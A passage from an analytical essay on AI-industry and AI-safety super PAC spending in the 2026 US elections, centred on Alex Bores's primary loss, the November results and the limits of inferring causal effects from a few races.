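| Bores has a 20% chance of winning | He lost |
| Lasher gets 35% | 39% |
| Bores gets 25% | 35% |
| Erik Bottcher gets 15% | He was not on the ballot |
| Everyone else gets 25% | 26% |
| Leading the Future probably enters the race (80%) | It did |
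| If a strong launch draws it in, it spends about $2 million | It spent about $8.2 million |

A candidate given a 20% chance of winning will usually lose, so the defeat is slight evidence for that forecast, and a win would not have been strong evidence against it. The same is true of Neyman's 30% forecast in April and the prediction markets' 38% in June.

The vote shares are more informative. Neyman expected Bores to lose by ten points, and he lost by four. Together, the two leaders beat Neyman's forecasts by 14 points, nearly the 15 he had allotted to Bottcher. Bores gained ten of those 14 points. He may have appealed more to voters who would have liked Bottcher, or the attacks and the $19 million may have made him better known; the totals are consistent with both.

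Neyman's largest error was about the opposition's budget. The result also shows why he warned readers not to scale up his estimated price per vote. At his April estimate of $700, $19.3 million would have won about 27,600 votes. Bores received about 31,500 votes on a turnout of 90,000. Even allowing for the votes he lost to Leading the Future's attacks, super PAC advertising can hardly have produced seven-eighths of his support. Much of that money must have won votes at a far higher price, or won none.

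### Rival accounts of the defeat

Brad Carson of Public First called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". He argued that the race showed how much money the AI safety side could raise, and that pressure from his super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. The first claim is plainly true, but the second is harder to accept in full because OpenAI's employees had also been pressing the company about that connection.

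Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, sees the race as a failed attempt at intimidation. He told Politico that Leading the Future entered it as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it "not a particularly imposing force". In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he adds that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress.

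Calvin's before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sitting legislator with a well-funded campaign would normally gain support as voters learned his name. Neyman had Bores at 25% before the first attack. The attacks also brought in much of the $19 million spent on Bores's side, so even if they helped him on balance, that may have been due more to other people's advertisements than to voters' anger.

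Leading the Future has said little about Bores's defeat. In its election-night statement, it referred to "strong and smart guardrails" but did not name him. When Axios asked about the defeat, Josh Vlasto replied that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework. Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the defeat. The group may also have had little to celebrate, because Lasher, the winner, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, which Bores did not support. On the night he won, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs or the environment.

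Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future should have supported Bores, because Lasher could do the industry more harm. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, also rejected Carson's account. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told Politico. He told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation, but could not.

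The primary may not have been a test of AI at all, because the two leading candidates were so similar that a voter who wanted strict AI laws could choose either. Voters also had plenty of reasons unrelated to AI to prefer Lasher. Jerry Nadler, who had held the seat for decades, endorsed him in February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reports that Lasher presented himself as the most experienced candidate and had long belonged to the city's Democratic establishment. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* notes that he represents the West Side in the Assembly and Bores the East Side, so each had a home base.

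This is the most convincing account of why Lasher won. It doesn't refute Carson or Calvin, who are mostly talking about the effect on politicians elsewhere, but it undercuts anyone, on either side, who cites the result as evidence of what Manhattan voters think about AI regulation. It also recalls the organiser's advice from Oregon. Bores and Lasher had both backed the RAISE Act, so people who wanted an ally in this seat would get one whichever of the two won, and $19 million was spent on the difference between them. That difference may have been real, since Bores wrote the act and understands the technology better than almost any legislator, but it was smaller than the difference between Bores and an opponent of the law.

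### Whether the attacks frightened other politicians

Leading the Future stood to gain from the campaign beyond Lasher's victory. Molly White, who tracks crypto and AI money, said before the vote in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that "one fairly junior congressperson" would not have an enormous effect on AI law in the next couple of years. She thought super PACs on both sides were mainly sending a message to other candidates. Kovacevich said the messages were that legislators who push AI rules without consulting the industry can expect Leading the Future to target them, and that those who lead on safety can expect Public First's support.

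A threat like this works if legislators believe they could be targeted too. By June, Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million, enough for about nine campaigns the size of the one against Bores. No second campaign on that scale followed. A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that another such attack was unlikely, and the group finished the year with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

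Some politicians evidently weren't afraid. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had proposed an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate, won in the same week that Bores lost, and said he would keep working on AI policy. Lasher promised to pursue much the same agenda as Bores. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge reports that by the autumn some general-election candidates were competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI regulation.

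All of this evidence comes from people who spoke up. Legislators who dropped a bill after reading about the $8 million, or softened an audit requirement to avoid trouble, would not say so publicly, so there may be many frightened legislators who do not appear in these sources. Most of those who say that the threat failed, including Calvin and Carson, also have an interest in other politicians believing them.

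Public First's spending may have reassured some legislators, but the group spent at least $12 million on one candidate, Bores, and cannot do that for every state legislator with an AI bill. A cautious politician may also notice that Bores still lost, after months of questions about who was paying for his support.

The crypto industry has used the same strategy for longer. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. When he lost, it said he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". In 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other seat and won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake got much of its leverage from lawmakers' fear, and that they now have much less reason to be afraid. If she is right, a reputation for ending careers can fade after one prominent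 failure. Leading the Future never had a clear success to build such a reputation on, because even in Manhattan it could not show that Bores would have won without its attacks.

AI money may even have become grounds for attacking a candidate. The Guardrails Alliance commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Campaigns acted as though this were true, although people readily say the same about almost any special interest and the sponsor wanted that answer.

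### Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel and the November results

Scott Wiener's victory in San Francisco is the clearest sign that writing an AI safety law need not end a political career. The national swing to the Democrats in November cannot explain his win, because he beat another Democrat. But the win is weak evidence about whether the law helped him. He was already a well-known state senator, and Leading the Future spent far more against Bores than on any other House primary.

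In Colorado's 8th district, the Democrat Manny Rutinel, who campaigned for AI regulation, unseated the Republican Gabe Evans. Public First's network spent $600,000 against Evans. White reports that You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen that works mainly on AI regulation, had also spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in his primary. After Bores's defeat, Carson had said he would welcome another fight with Leading the Future in Colorado, but the group spent its money elsewhere. Rutinel's win gave the safety side a friendly member of Congress, but Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night and were likely to win a seat like his anyway.

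The industry's largest spending on a competitive race in November was in South Carolina. Leading the Future's Republican super PAC, American Mission, and the pro-data-centre group Building the Future together spent $4.8 million over the whole campaign to help the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. White puts the spending at nearly $4.1 million, and Gage, using federal records, puts it at $3.2 million. They probably counted different groups or stopped at different dates.

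The table gives some of the other races in which the networks spent, with figures from Sataua and White.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
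| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general election it entered, but also lists its win with Moskowitz in Florida. That race was closer than the one it lost in Montana. The Florida race deserves more attention than it got. The two networks backed opposite sides there, as they had in Manhattan, and the safety network's candidate lost despite more than three times as much money.

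Candidates' party explains these results better than AI money does. Gage names 11 races in November between a Republican and a non-Republican in which either network had backed a candidate. The Republican lost all of them except Nebraska, so predicting a Republican loss each time would have been right in ten races. Predicting a win for Public First's candidate, or a loss for Leading the Future's where Public First had none, would have been right in seven.

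The same problem affects the best record of the year. Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance campaign against politicians with ties to the AI industry, and all their general-election targets lost. Gage scores this as 11 for 11, but Jon Husted, whom Brown defeated in Ohio, was on both lists, so there were ten targets. Nine were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles. The national swing cannot explain his defeat, so it would be a better case to study than the other nine.

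Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), writing in *AISN #85*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, conclude that AI's effect on the results is unclear. They cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of other issues, such as corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Their conclusion is easier to trust because a bolder one would have benefited their organisation.

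### Why safe seats inflate a win rate

A super PAC can back mostly winners without changing the outcome of any race. Fairshake's spokesman told a newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and ten of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed losing candidates.

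AI groups chose their races in a similar way. According to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), crypto and AI super PACs together spent in 105 contests whose outcome was never in doubt and in only 44 competitive ones, and none of the major networks backed an underdog. Sledge suggests that money in safe seats is meant to gain a few allies in Congress, where a handful of members can be enough to stop a law. On that view, the spending should be judged by how those members vote, not by the win rate, and the new Congress has not yet met.

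White found that nearly three-quarters of crypto and AI money went to competitive races, while Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. These findings can both be right because they cover different spending. White includes crypto's $64 million in Ohio and counts close primaries such as the one in Manhattan. Sledge counts only AI groups and only general elections, in an analysis published five days before the vote. By 26 October the two main networks had spent $8.5 million on the general election, about a sixth of their spending on primaries, and most of it went to safe seats. Leading the Future's general-election spending then rose from $7.4 million to about $10 million by the end, too small an increase to change the pattern.

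Groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, by Gage's count, compared with $27.9 million by Leading the Future's side. These totals contradict the common picture of a rich industry outspending a few worried researchers. A lack of money doesn't explain the safety side's defeats in 2026, or those of Leading the Future, which had more than $20 million left over.

### What a few hand-picked races can establish

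Leading the Future attacked Bores because he had written a strong bill and looked beatable, and Public First defended him because of the attack. Both networks mostly supported candidates who were likely to win. Comparing candidates who received AI money with those who did not would therefore mix the effect of the money with the reasons for giving it.

There are also too few races to measure the effect of a network's support. Suppose that support raised a candidate's chance of winning a close race from 50% to 60%, which would be a large effect. Even if the network picked its candidates by lottery, a study would need about 390 races with its support and 390 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The crypto and AI industries together spent in 44 competitive contests in 2026.

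A few cases can still disprove sweeping claims. The Flynn and Husted races show that heavy spending does not guarantee a win. Wiener and Fiefia show that a legislator can oppose the AI industry and win his next election. Bores shows that the author of an AI safety law can come within four points of winning a crowded primary, though he had $19 million of help. These cases do not show how likely such outcomes are for the next candidate. Nor can Bores's better result than Flynn's be attributed to his experience alone, because the two men differed in nearly everything else.

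Leading the Future and Public First both say they will return in 2028, and either could learn more then than anyone did in 2026. Either could show its online advertisements in a randomly chosen half of a district's neighbourhoods and compare the precinct results afterwards, as political scientists have done in other races. This would measure the effect on votes, but not whether attacks deter legislators. To find that out, someone would have to interview legislators in confidence, or compare the AI bills they introduced before and after a colleague became a target.
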